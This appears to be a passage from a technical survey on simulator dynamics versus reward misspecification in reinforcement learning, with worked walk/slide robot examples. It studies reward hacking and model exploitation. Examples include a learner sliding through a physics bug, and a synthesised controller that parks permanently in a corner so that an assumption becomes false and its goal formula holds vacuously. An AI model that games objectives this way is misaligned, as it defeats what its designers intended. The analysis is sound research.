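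Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, can mislead if it assumes the wrong dynamics. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. They prove that, under the standard models of behaviour, inference with the wrong dynamics cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, however small the mistake about the dynamics. This is a worst-case result over all possible rewards, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid it.

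This gives the broad view a better argument than the definition alone does, because whether two rewards are equivalent can depend on T. A defender of the narrow view can reply that R(s, a, s′) is the same function under any dynamics and only its consequences differ. That seems right, but only if the reward keeps the next state as an input. Averaging over next states to get R(s, a) builds the simulator's transition probabilities into the reward, which then depends on the dynamics.

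### Why fix the dynamics

Fixing T is a sensible choice for a theorem about rewards, because any disagreement between J₁ and J₂ must then come from the rewards. Value is also linear in the reward, which makes the argument from price lists work, but not in the transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues lose little generality within their chosen question, because Theorem 1 holds for every T.

Holding the dynamics fixed in a definition does not show that they lie outside the specification. An economist who studies how shoppers respond to prices may hold their incomes fixed without assuming that income has no effect on what they buy. Skalse and colleagues also fix the discount factor, which the narrow view counts as part of the task, so a defender of that view cannot argue that whatever the definition holds fixed must belong to the world rather than to the task.

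The dynamics also limit which rankings of policies a reward function can express. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states and two actions, where the action determines the next state. Its four deterministic policies can be ranked in 24 ways without ties, but reward functions can produce only 12 of those rankings. If the actions had no effect on the next state, the number would fall to eight, because the better action in one state could no longer depend on what the agent does in the other.

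*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) judges performance under a single set of true dynamics, but still treats those dynamics as something a designer might have to specify. It distinguishes two reasons a designer may be uncertain about the transition probabilities. The designer may not know how the world works, or may know in principle but not have spent the time needed to write it down as a program. The paper assumes that the designer has only the second kind of uncertainty about the reward. A simulator can be wrong for either reason. For example, the maker of a robot simulator may never have measured the friction of the floor, but presumably knew that legs are solid and didn't include that in the code.

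## Definitions that compare one set of dynamics with another

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reverses the approach of Skalse and colleagues. It fixes the reward and compares two sets of dynamics. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable, relative to a task (an MDP without T) and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π) < J_T′(π′).

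The slide meets this definition because, under the same reward function, sliding scores higher than walking in the simulator but lower in reality. The term "model exploitation" comes from research on world models, which are transition models that an agent learns from data, but the definition applies equally to a hand-written physics engine.

The definition depends only on how the two models rank policies by value. A simulator that doubled the value of every policy would not be exploitable, but a very accurate one would be if it reversed the order of a single pair of policies. The definition is also symmetric, so it doesn't specify which of the two models is the real one.

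### Why the earlier proof does not carry over

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every imperfect proxy is hackable, but replacing the reward R with the dynamics T in their proof does not give the same result for simulators, because value is linear in the reward but not in the dynamics. If a designer averages two reward functions, the value of every policy is the average of its values under the two. Suppose the designer instead averages the dynamics, so that slides succeed with probability 0.475, halfway between 0.9 in the simulator and 0.05 in reality. If value were linear in the dynamics, always sliding would be worth 6.00, the average of its 8.90 in the simulator and 3.10 in reality. It is actually worth 8.10, because a robot that fails can try again, and a success rate near one half gets it to Goal fairly soon.

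Skalse and colleagues found safe proxies for finite sets of policies by changing the reward function R into −R, which reverses every preference. The transition function T can't be negated in the same way, because its probabilities have to be non-negative and sum to 1.

The old argument still works if the agent can toss a coin at the start and then follow one of two policies throughout, because the value of that mixture is an average of the two policies' values under any dynamics. Ordinary policies, which choose an action at each step based on the current state, need a different proof.

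### The value inversion theorem

Theorem 1 of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies to value functions regardless of why they differ. A value function is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two value functions are equivalent if they rank all policies identically. The theorem states that if neither value function is trivial, the two are not equivalent, and the set of policies contains an open set, then the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

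The proof uses small changes to a policy. In the walk/slide example, a policy has one number that matters, the probability q of sliding. Starting from pure walking, raising q increases value in the simulator at a rate of 1.19 and decreases it in reality at a rate of 1.34, so any small increase produces an inversion. When a policy has more than one such number, each value function has a gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. Unless the two gradients point the same way, some small step raises one value and lowers the other.

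In the remaining case, the gradients point the same way at every policy in the open set. The proof has to show that the two functions then agree about all policies. It uses the fact that value is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. In the simulator, for instance, the value is 10 − 1/(0.55 + 0.36q). If an equation between such functions holds throughout a small region, it holds everywhere, so agreement within the open set extends to all policies.

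Under the theorem, an error can cause an inversion even when it leaves the order of the basic actions unchanged. Suppose the robot can also hop, which succeeds with probability 0.7 in both the simulator and reality, and the bug is mild, so that sliding succeeds with probability 0.9 in the simulator and 0.8 in reality. Both sets of dynamics rank sliding above hopping and hopping above walking. But a robot that slides 55% of the time and walks otherwise succeeds with probability 0.72 per step in the simulator and 0.665 in reality, so it does better than hopping in the simulator and worse in reality.

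The theorem implies that every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of transition models is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set. As with rewards, considering only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't prevent this. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues is the special case for two rewards.

How much the inversions matter depends on their size, which the theorem does not cover. On a 10-point scale, the mixture of sliding and walking scores 0.03 higher than hopping in the simulator and 0.06 lower in reality, differences too small to worry an engineer.

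### Finite sets of policies

Skalse and colleagues found that an imperfect proxy reward can be safe when the set of policies is finite. Their original theorem required only that the set contain two policies with different visit counts, which is slightly too weak a condition. Suppose the robot can only always walk or always slide. A non-trivial reward gives one of these policies a higher value than the other. A second non-trivial reward either ranks them the same way, which makes the two rewards equivalent, or ranks them the opposite way, which makes them hackable. The same holds for any number of policies whose visit counts lie on one line, because value either rises or falls along the whole line, so the corrected theorem excludes such sets. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* treats the omission as a minor oversight, which seems fair, since few interesting sets of policies are like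 that.

Even the corrected theorem has no counterpart for dynamics. In a counterexample, an agent moves between two rooms, each with a red button and a blue button, and is equally likely to start in either. It earns 1 for pressing red in the first room or blue in the second. One policy always presses the rewarded button and earns 10 in total if γ is 0.9. Another always presses the wrong button and earns nothing. A third always presses red, which earns a reward only in the first room, so its total falls strictly between the other two however the agent moves between the rooms. The three policies therefore rank in the same order under every transition model, so there is no non-equivalent pair of models to classify as safe or unsafe.

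The paper misleadingly introduces this result by saying that exploitation persists in finite sets of policies. In the counterexample, exploitation cannot happen, because no error about the rooms, however large, could mislead a designer choosing among these three policies.

Other finite sets allow an imperfect but safe simulator. If the robot must always walk, always hop or always slide, and the real success rates are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.05, a simulator that wrongly gives hopping 0.5 makes it tie with walking but reverses no preference. It is an open question exactly which tasks and finite sets allow this.

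### How far ahead a wrong model can safely look

Because exact safety is rare, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a version with a tolerance. Two transition models are ε-exploitable if some policy scores more than ε higher than another under one model and more than ε lower under the other model.

Let δ be the largest share of probability that the two models place differently for any state and action. For sliding it is 0.85. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no pair of policies is ε-exploitable as long as 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, is at most

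H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With a model error δ of 0.01 and a tolerance ε of 1, the square root is √400 = 20, and the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11. That permits a discount factor of up to about 0.91. A rougher rule, √(ε/δ), gives a horizon of 10.

The formula rests on a bound that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved for the difference between one policy's values in two models. Writing h for the effective horizon, the difference is at most

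B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

At h = 11 and δ = 0.01, B is exactly 1. Suppose the first policy's value were more than 1 higher than the second's under one model, and more than 1 lower under the other. The errors in the two policies' values would then add up to more than 2, so at least one of them would exceed the bound.

Older versions of the bound used γδh², which gives 1.1 here, not much worse. With larger errors, the older bound becomes useless. For the slide, with δ = 0.85 and a horizon of 10, it is 76.5, although no policy can earn more than 10. Lobel and Parr explain that the usual proof assumes the model can misplace additional probability at every step, so the total soon exceeds 1. They instead track how much probability the two models still place in the same states, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. This lowers the bound for the slide to 8.84.

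The guarantee is tight in that some pair of models attains it, but it can be very conservative for a given pair. Walking and sliding are ε-exploitable only for tolerances below 0.72, the margin by which sliding scores higher than walking in the simulator.

That figure also shows a weakness in the definition with a tolerance. When ε is 1, the simulator and reality are not ε-exploitable, because sliding's advantage in the simulator is within the tolerance. A learner that maximises value will still choose to slide, and it loses 5.08 in value in reality. Lobel and Parr bound this loss, which a designer would probably rather know. The best policy in the wrong model falls short of the best real policy by at most 2B. Inside the safe horizon, B is at most ε, so the loss is at most 2ε, which is 2 in the case with a horizon of 11.

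The proposed remedy, a smaller γ, is a little awkward for the narrow view, which counts γ as part of the task, because the designer would be changing the task to guard against bad physics. The robot would also still slide in the simulator, since the action with the better chance of success has the higher value at every positive discount factor. A smaller γ would only shorten the horizon, which makes the resulting loss count for less.

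### Every exploitation can be rewritten as a reward hack

Proposition 3 of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* seems at first to favour the broad view. For any pair of transition models that is exploitable under a reward function R, there is a second reward function, R′, such that R and R′ are hackable under one of the models alone. So one can describe any failure caused by wrong dynamics as one caused by a wrong reward.

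R′ equals the simulator visit counts of the policy that does better in reality minus those of the policy that does better in the simulator. For the robot, R′ = F(walk) − F(slide), assuming that it takes the same action in Goal under both policies.

| | Visits when walking | Visits when sliding | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, in Start | 1.82 | 0 | +1.82 |
| Slide, in Start | 0 | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| Being at Goal | 8.18 | 8.90 | −0.72 |

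In the simulator, walking has a value of −2.58 under R′ and sliding has a value of −7.61. Under the original reward, sliding has the higher value there, so the two rewards are hackable. The construction always works because the gap between the two policies' values under R′ is the sum of the squares of the last column, here 5.03, which cannot be negative.

The rewriting is valid, but R′ is not what the designer wants. It gives the robot a reward of −0.72 for every step it spends at Goal. A better walker that succeeded nine times in ten would score −4.40, while the ordinary walker scores −2.58. If the robot could also stand still, its reward under R′ for doing so would be 0, because neither policy takes that action, and the best behaviour would be never to leave Start.

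The recipe also uses reality only to decide which policy should rank first. A coin toss could decide instead, and the recipe would still produce a "true reward" that agreed with the result for any two policies with different visit counts. The existence of R′ is therefore no evidence that the designer's reward was wrong. A penalty for sliding would be a more believable true reward, but only if someone objects to sliding, and the proposition doesn't establish that anyone does.

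The translation fails in the other direction, because some errors in the reward cannot be restated as errors in the dynamics. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each press of a red button, when the designer wanted it to press the blue one. The actual and intended rewards give opposite rankings to a policy that always presses red and one that always presses blue, so the pair of rewards is hackable. But each press earns its reward immediately, regardless of the robot's state or what happens next, so changing the dynamics does not change either policy's value and could not have reversed the ranking.

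The counterexample works only for a restricted set of policies, such as these two. If the robot could press red in one room and blue in another, its earnings would depend on how often it visited each room, so the dynamics would matter again. The counterexample still shows that some bad rewards cannot be redescribed as bad simulators.

### Corrections built from the real dynamics

Two methods from 2020 turn errors in the dynamics into reward terms that are somewhat useful in practice. Unlike R′, they use information about how the real world behaves.

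Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, consider a simulator and a real environment that share everything except their dynamics. They train the agent in the simulator but add to the reward, for each transition,

Δr = log T_real(s′ | s, a) − log T_sim(s′ | s, a).

The correction is zero where the simulator is right and negative where it makes a transition too likely. For a successful slide it is log(0.05/0.9), or −2.89. For a failed slide, which the simulator makes too rare, it is log(0.95/0.1), or +2.25. Since slides usually succeed in the simulator, the average charge is 2.38 per slide. The value of sliding drops from 8.90 to 6.29, and the agent walks. (The method also adds a bonus for randomness in the policy, which these figures leave out.)

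Eysenbach and colleagues estimate Δr without knowing the transition probabilities. They train two classifiers to predict whether a transition came from the simulator or the real environment. One classifier takes the state, action and next state as input, and the other takes only the state and action. The difference between their predictions isolates the information added by the next state, which gives the estimate of Δr. Training the classifiers requires a modest amount of experience from the real environment.

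Eysenbach and colleagues' "real" environments were all simulated. In three of the main tests, the agent practised with a working robot and then controlled one with a disabled joint. In a fourth, the practice environment left out an obstacle. On three of these four tasks, the method matched or beat an agent trained directly in the target environment, with five to ten times less experience there. Eysenbach and colleagues also trained one agent without the correction for 100,000 steps while recording what the correction would have been. It fell steadily as the agent learned to use the joint that would later be broken. After they switched the correction on, it rose back to zero over about a million steps.

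In another test, a simulated humanoid received no task reward. Practice episodes always lasted 300 steps, but in the target environment an episode ended when the humanoid fell. With the correction alone, it learned to stay upright for nearly the whole episode. Its entire training objective therefore came from a difference in dynamics, but only if the end of an episode counts as part of the dynamics. White's scheme puts it in the discount, which is part of the task, so under that scheme the two environments have different tasks.

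Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that "inaccuracies in dynamics can be compensated for via the reward function", but their guarantee assumes that the best real policy also does well in the simulator, and that every transition possible in reality is possible there too. The correction also doesn't grow with the reward, whose scale is arbitrary. If the reward at Goal were 10 per step instead of 1, sliding would be worth 86.4 after the correction and walking 81.8, so the agent would slide unless somebody scaled the correction up as well. According to *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024), the learned policy usually does worse once deployed. The correction makes the agent's experience in the simulator resemble good real trajectories, but the same policy produces different trajectories when the dynamics change. The paper adds a second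 stage in which a new policy learns to reproduce the simulated trajectories in the target environment.

The other method is for agents that learn a world model from a fixed set of recorded data. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) begins with an exact formula for how much a wrong model overstates a policy's value. For each state and action, G is the average real value of the next state under the model's dynamics, minus the average under the real dynamics. Subtracting γG from the reward at each step makes the policy's value in the model equal to its real value.

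If the robot always slides, Start is worth 3.10 and Goal is worth 10 under the real dynamics, a difference of 6.90. The probability of reaching Goal is 0.85 higher in the simulator than in reality, so G is 0.85 × 6.90 = 5.86, and γG is 5.28. In the previous section, this penalty made sliding worth the same in the simulator as in reality.

But the right penalty depends on the policy. If a robot nearly always walks, an occasional failed slide has little effect, because the robot walks at the next step. The value of Start is then about 8.18, and the exact penalty per slide is only 1.39. A reward function cannot assign penalties of both 5.28 and 1.39 to the same action in the same state. Calculating either penalty also requires knowing the policy's real value, which is what the designer was trying to find out.

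Yu and colleagues therefore settle for a lower bound. They subtract λu(s, a), where u is at least as large as the model's error and λ accounts for the most harm such an error could do. For the slide this comes to 0.9 × 10 × 0.85 = 7.65, which lowers the value of sliding in the simulator to 0.49, below the real 3.10. In reality, the resulting policy is guaranteed to score at least what any other policy scores minus twice the penalties that other policy would incur in the model. Walking incurs none, so the robot will do at least as well as it would by walking. The drawback is that the penalty ignores the direction of the error, so the method would discourage hopping even if hopping worked better in reality than in the model.

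The guarantee assumes that u is reliable. In practice, Yu and colleagues train several models and use the largest of their uncertainty estimates. They concede that this approach has no theoretical guarantee, but it often works. In one test, they took data from a simulated four-legged robot running straight ahead and used it to train a policy to run at an angle of 30 degrees. Their method scored about 2,531, while the algorithm it modifies, which has no penalty, scored 14. On one dataset for a hopping robot, however, the penalised version scored 24 and the unpenalised version 56. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the same kind of penalty to world models for real robots.

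An uncertainty penalty would help little against a collision bug. The penalty relies on signs of uncertainty, such as the differing predictions that models tend to make when trained on too little data. But copies of a physics engine that lets legs overlap would all predict that sliding works.

### Whether a reward can stand in for the physics

The methods of Eysenbach and of Yu show that a designer can often get the right behaviour out of a wrong simulator by changing only the reward, although in general the reward can't fully make up for the wrong physics.

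In the original bug, sliding succeeds with probability 0.9 in the simulator and 0.05 in reality. Suppose the robot can also hop, which succeeds with probability 0.7 in both. In reality, policies with the same overall chance of success per step are equally good, but in the simulator the ones that slide more reach Goal sooner. A reward function can cancel that advantage within one group of equally good policies, but it can do so for every group at once only by making all policies tie. So no reward function written for the faulty simulator gives all policies the ranking they have in reality, and by the value inversion theorem, every non-trivial one puts some pair in the wrong order.

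With the penalty of 7.65, for example, the simulator correctly ranks pure hopping first. But it ranks walking (8.18) above a policy that hops nine times in ten and otherwise slides (7.64), although in reality that policy is better (8.51 against 8.18). Getting the best policy right may be all an engineer needs, provided that training finds it.

This is fairly good evidence against one form of the broad view, on which a wrong simulator is just a wrong reward written differently. A weaker form is still tenable, on which the designer is responsible for both the reward and the simulator because the agent's behaviour depends on both. Methods can correct for model error in either the reward or the dynamics, and the choice is mostly a matter of engineering convenience. Yu and colleagues contrast their penalty with a method called MOReL, which leaves the reward for ordinary steps unchanged and edits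 the dynamics so that an episode ends wherever the model is too uncertain. Besides the correction of Eysenbach and colleagues, *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) lists a method that penalises the rewards of simulated transitions and another that discards transitions whose predicted consequences look wrong.

The subject of the correction seems less open to dispute: Δr measures the difference between the simulator and a particular floor. If the robot moves to another floor, someone has to estimate Δr again, but the reward for reaching Goal can stay the same. If someone fixes the simulator, Δr vanishes even though the robot's purpose hasn't changed, whereas an animator's penalty for sliding would remain.

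People can also judge the physics separately from the goal. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes two recorded paths through a maze, one of which reaches the exit in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. Someone asked which path is better at the task may well choose the shortcut, and a reward learned from that answer would encourage more of them. The same person may reject the shortcut if asked which path is more realistic. *RENEW* uses answers about realism to repair the world model, and directs its questions to the places where the model is most uncertain. With 1,600 answers, the accuracy of models of ten-by-ten mazes rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. The answers came from a program that knew the true maze, so the experiment shows that such judgements contain enough information to repair a model, but it did not test whether people would supply them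 reliably.

None of this proves the narrow view. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses "task" to mean an MDP without its dynamics, but its theorems would be just as true if it used another word. The argument from Δr also needs a floor that somebody can measure, and Code Bullet's robot has none. The formula for Δr would work equally well with the physics the robot's maker had in mind, but the result could then be either a correction to a mistaken belief about the game or a new request about how the robot should move.

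## Methods that read a specification together with its assumed environment

In inverse reward design (Hadfield-Menell et al.), the agent receives the written reward and a model of the environment the designer wrote it for. It uses both to infer what the true reward might be.

In the paper's running example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, and her training environment has none. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so the missing penalty is no evidence that she would let the robot drive through lava.

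### From a written reward to a range of true ones

The method scores a trajectory ξ by a weighted sum of its features, wᵀφ(ξ), where φ might count the steps on grass and on dirt. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w* the weights she really wants, and M̃ the environment, without a reward, that she had in mind. The method assumes that she tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in M̃:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w*ᵀφ(ξ)])

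The expectation runs over the trajectories the agent would follow in M̃ if it were given w̃. The number β measures Alice's skill. At zero she picks rewards at random, and at high values she nearly always picks the best one available. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w*) · exp(β w*ᵀφ̃) / Z(w*),

where φ̃ holds the average feature counts that her reward produces in M̃, and Z(w*) adds up the same exponential over every reward she could have written. Without Z, a candidate that assigned high reward to all behaviour would look well supported. Computing it exactly means solving a planning problem for each possible reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.

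The agent still has to decide what to do with the result. Maximising expected reward would amount to planning with the average weights, which throws the uncertainty away. Instead, the agent draws a sample of plausible weights and picks the trajectory whose worst case is best:

ξ = argmax over ξ of the minimum over w of wᵀφ(ξ).

The worst case depends on where each reward function's zero lies, so the rewards need a common reference point. In preliminary tests, the average feature counts from training worked best as that point. With this choice, the agent falls back on behaviour like that seen in training.

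The main experiment on inverse reward design used grid maps. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps were 5% lava. In the simple version, the agent had a separate indicator for each terrain. It reliably avoided the lava, while an agent that took the reward literally drove through it. A harder version had no lava indicator. Each terrain instead produced noisy readings in 50 dimensions, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. Inverse reward design still helped, but much less when the reward relied on a terrain classifier, because the classifier could label lava as the target before the agent evaluated it.

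These tests changed the terrain but not the rules of movement, and the agent always received the correct M̃. They therefore provide good evidence about unfamiliar states but little evidence about faulty physics.

### When the training environment has a bug

Suppose the true reward in the walk/slide example is one of two candidates. A designer indifferent to sliding wants 1 per step at Goal, while one averse to sliding wants the same reward minus 2 per slide. Either designer could have written either reward, and the agent receives the one without the slide penalty. Assume that β is 1, the candidates have equal prior probability, and the agent always follows the best policy for the reward it is given.

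| Environment used as M̃ | Plain reward leads to | Penalised reward leads to | Chance that an indifferent designer writes the plain reward | Chance that an averse designer does | Inferred chance of aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy simulator | Slide | Walk | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Physics the designer had in mind | Walk | Walk | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Given the buggy simulator, the agent reasons that a designer who disliked sliding would have penalised it, and concludes that sliding is probably fine. Assuming a more skilled designer makes this inference worse, and with β at 5, the inferred chance that the designer dislikes sliding falls below 0.1%. Given the intended physics, the agent learns nothing about sliding from the reward. It then plans for the worst case, in which sliding in the simulator is worth 6.70 and walking is worth 8.18, so it walks.

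The formal definition favours the intended physics, because it describes M̃ as the environment in which the designer believes the agent will act. But the obvious thing to give the agent is the simulator's code, which differs from the intended physics exactly when it has a bug the designer does not know about. The right M̃ can also change during a project. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) points out that designers usually watch the agent, adjust the reward and try again. A designer who had watched the robot slide and left the reward alone would have given evidence that they did not mind the sliding.

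Even with the right M̃, the method represents uncertainty only about the reward. If the agent were certain that its designer would accept any gait, it would slide in the simulator and fail on a real floor. It walks in the example because the designer might still be averse to sliding. The same caution would make the low-friction robot walk, even though sliding works for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this kind of drawback, noting that a risk-averse robot avoids a giant pot of gold as readily as lava, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will help.

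Mindermann and colleagues developed such questions. In their example, Alice tunes a flight-booking assistant until it buys the right ticket from one list, but she forgets to account for her dislike of overnight flights. The assistant then asks her to choose between two reward functions that would lead it to buy different, imperfect tickets, and her choice reveals the dislike. In tests with simulated answers, the method outperformed ordinary inverse reward design in new environments after five small questions. A question about the slide would need careful wording, because a designer who sees the robot glide across the screen might approve, then object after learning that real legs cannot do that.

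These methods depend on the designer having fitted the written reward to an environment. The independence assumption of Marklund and colleagues rules that out, so in their model a missing lava penalty would mean the same thing whether or not the designer had ever seen lava. In *RDA* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, the reward also depends on the environment. The designer supplies an instruction and an environment, including its dynamics, as separate inputs, and the reward is whatever makes a learner follow that instruction in that environment.

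### Assumptions imply guarantees

Inverse reward design leaves the designer's assumptions about the world to be supplied as a model. In reactive synthesis, a branch of formal methods, the designer writes them down as logic. A program takes a formula and builds a controller that is guaranteed to satisfy it, whatever the environment does. Few useful formulas can be satisfied against every conceivable environment, so the usual form is

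A ⇒ G,

where A states what the environment will do and G what the controller must achieve. Both can include safety conditions (something never happens) and liveness conditions (something keeps happening, however long one waits).

An implication is also true when its first half is false. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) illustrates the consequence with a robot in a maze three cells wide and two high. Walls separate the upper and lower cells at both ends, so the robot can only change rows in the middle column. It must keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners. A moving obstacle shares the maze, and the robot could never get through if the obstacle stayed in the middle column. The designer therefore assumes that the obstacle keeps visiting the lower left and upper right corners.

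A sensible controller would make the robot wait for the obstacle to pass. The synthesis tool slugs instead produced one that, once the obstacle has gone up, moves the robot into the lower left corner and keeps it there forever. The obstacle can then no longer visit that corner, so A is false and A ⇒ G is true, even though the robot never does its job again.

The robot cannot force the obstacle to move, so requiring A and G together would not work. Majumdar and colleagues instead require the controller to be non-conflicting, which means that after any finite sequence of moves, the obstacle must still have some way of meeting its liveness conditions. A robot that parks in the corner for good fails this test, but one that leaves the way open passes, even if the obstacle never takes it. Because the test depends on what the obstacle could have done as well as what it did, no extra clause about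 individual runs can express it, and they had to change the synthesis algorithm.

In the maze benchmarks, the standard algorithm's controllers blocked the obstacle every time. For a maze 20 rows high, the algorithm took 21 seconds to find a blocking controller with 64 states. The new algorithm took 201 seconds and its controller needed 5,799 states, but the extra time and size were worthwhile because the smaller controller was useless. When the obstacle could move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, blocking was impossible, and the standard algorithm produced proper controllers too. As with the slide, the problem could be fixed by changing either what counted as success or the dynamics.

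A designer can also check the assumption before building anything. In *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*, Brenguier (2018) proves that, for a broad class of formulas, the assumptions a controller cannot falsify are exactly those the environment can always make true by its own moves. The obstacle's assumption fails this test because the obstacle cannot reach a corner where the robot is sitting. An assumption that passes is that a network will eventually acknowledge a message sent repeatedly.

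The non-conflicting test itself assumes, as Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge, that the environment is free to make any move the model allows. If the obstacle had to recharge its battery at the lower left before going up, a robot waiting in the wrong place could still block it.

### Where solid legs would go in the formula

For the sliding robot, the assumption A might be that legs never overlap, and G that the robot reaches Goal. This assumption is a safety condition, and safety assumptions in this kind of synthesis define which moves the environment can make. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) sets up its problem this way. A controller built from the formula would never make the robot slide by overlapping its legs, because the game it was built for has no such move.

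A reinforcement learner gets its transitions from the simulator, so writing A down does not stop it from finding the bug. Rewarding the learner for making A ⇒ G true would make matters worse, because it could overlap its legs once, which makes A false and the implication true, and then stay in Start forever. The non-conflicting test would not prevent this, since it protects only liveness assumptions.

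Assumptions can also be wrong. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) warns that engineers may choose them to make synthesis succeed rather than to describe the environment where the system will run. In the extreme case, Brenguier notes, an engineer can assume the goal itself, which leaves the controller nothing to do.

When observations contradict an assumption, the method in the same 2026 paper adds the new behaviour to the description of the environment, and weakens the goal only if no controller can otherwise succeed. *Automated Robot Recovery* distinguishes assumptions about what a robot's skills achieve, which its repair process may revise, from "hard" assumptions, which it may not. The assumption that a slide reaches Goal would be revisable. Both methods respond to a surprise about the world first by correcting their description of it, as the narrow view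 does with the slide.

### Facts, wishes and the machine

The same problem arises in ordinary software engineering, where nobody is training an agent. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, distinguish statements in the indicative mood, which describe how the environment is regardless of the machine, from statements in the optative mood, which express what somebody wants. A course page, the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, gives the definitions from their 1997 paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. A requirement is a wish of the customer's. Domain knowledge is a relevant fact about the environment. A specification is a wish that a machine can carry out directly. The three fit together as

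S, E ⊢ R,

meaning that the requirement R follows from the specification S together with the environment's properties E.

Their example is a turnstile at a zoo. The requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The software cannot detect entries or compel payments, but it can detect pushes on the barrier and lock it. It must therefore lock the barrier within 760 milliseconds of the push that uses up the last payment, because a hydraulic damper guarantees at least that long between one push and the next. If the damper wore out, the software could meet its specification and a visitor could still get in free. The repair would be a new damper or faster software, and the requirement would not change.

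Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* discusses an Airbus A320 that had a serious incident while landing in the rain at Warsaw. The braking logic may have assumed that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway, which is false when a plane skids on standing water. Van Lamsweerde adds that engineers can negotiate or weaken a statement of what is wanted, but not a statement of fact.

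In Jackson and Zave's terms, the designer of the sliding robot had a sound requirement, but the simulator was a false statement of domain knowledge. Their "specification" corresponds most closely to the policy, which describes what the machine does, rather than to the requirement or the simulator. Both the broad and the narrow view apply the word to more things than Jackson and Zave do.

The scheme assumes that the environment exists before the machine does, which was true of the turnstile. For Code Bullet's robot, the programmer also chose the physics, so "legs are solid" was at first a statement of what the programmer wanted. Jackson and Zave observe that such statements become facts once somebody has built the system successfully. This simulator had a bug, so the statement remained false. The overlap is therefore an unmet requirement on the simulator, which is closer to the broad view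 than anything one could say about a model of real hardware.

### Tasks written without an environment

Other researchers have tried to remove the environment from the task specification. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, compare a reward function to a program, the environment to its input and the resulting policy to its output. They want one program to work on every input, but they show that reward functions can fail to do this. Their aim is close to White's separation of task and dynamics.

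Suppose a robot should maximise its chance of reaching a goal without ever entering a bad state, such as a collision. The action Scrape passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. The action Gamble reaches the goal without entering a bad state with probability 1 − p, and otherwise gets stuck in a bad state forever. Gamble is always the right choice, since Scrape never succeeds.

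Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty of r for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.8. If p is 0.1, any r above 0.16 makes it choose Gamble, but if p is 0.3, no value of r does. Being stuck forever counts as 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 bad steps, so when p is 0.3, Gamble incurs an average of 1.5 bad steps, compared with 1 for Scrape, and raising the penalty only makes Gamble worse. A reward that is correct in one environment can therefore be wrong in another where the floor is more slippery.

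Littman and colleagues write the task instead as "not bad until goal", in a variant of temporal logic. Their method adds a memory of whether the robot has already entered a bad state, so that a second bad step costs nothing extra, and the robot then chooses Gamble at any p below 1. (The paper names the other action at this point, apparently by mistake.)

Ordinary temporal logic would be too brittle for learning. To satisfy "stay in the good state forever", an agent would have to distinguish a probability of exactly 1 of staying there from one just below it, which no finite amount of experience allows. A variant of the logic gives each condition a constant chance of expiring at every step, which limits the harm that a small error in the learned dynamics can do.

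A large error in the simulator's dynamics can lead a robot to learn the wrong behavior. For example, a robot's task might be "eventually Goal", with a 0.1 chance of expiring after each failed step. In the simulator, walking succeeds with probability 0.91 and sliding with probability 0.99. In reality, sliding succeeds with probability 0.34. The formula is correct in both environments, but a robot trained in the simulator learns to slide. An environment-independent task can be used in a new environment without rewriting, but the agent has to learn or plan again there.

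The designer could write "no overlap until Goal". This is a better repair than penalizing every slide, because it would stop the slide in the buggy simulator but still allow a low-friction robot to slide without overlap. However, it requires a simulator that can report overlaps and a designer who has thought of them. It also puts an assumption about legs in the part of the formula reserved for goals, where a later engineer could easily mistake it for a preference about gait.

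### Writing down which dynamics matter

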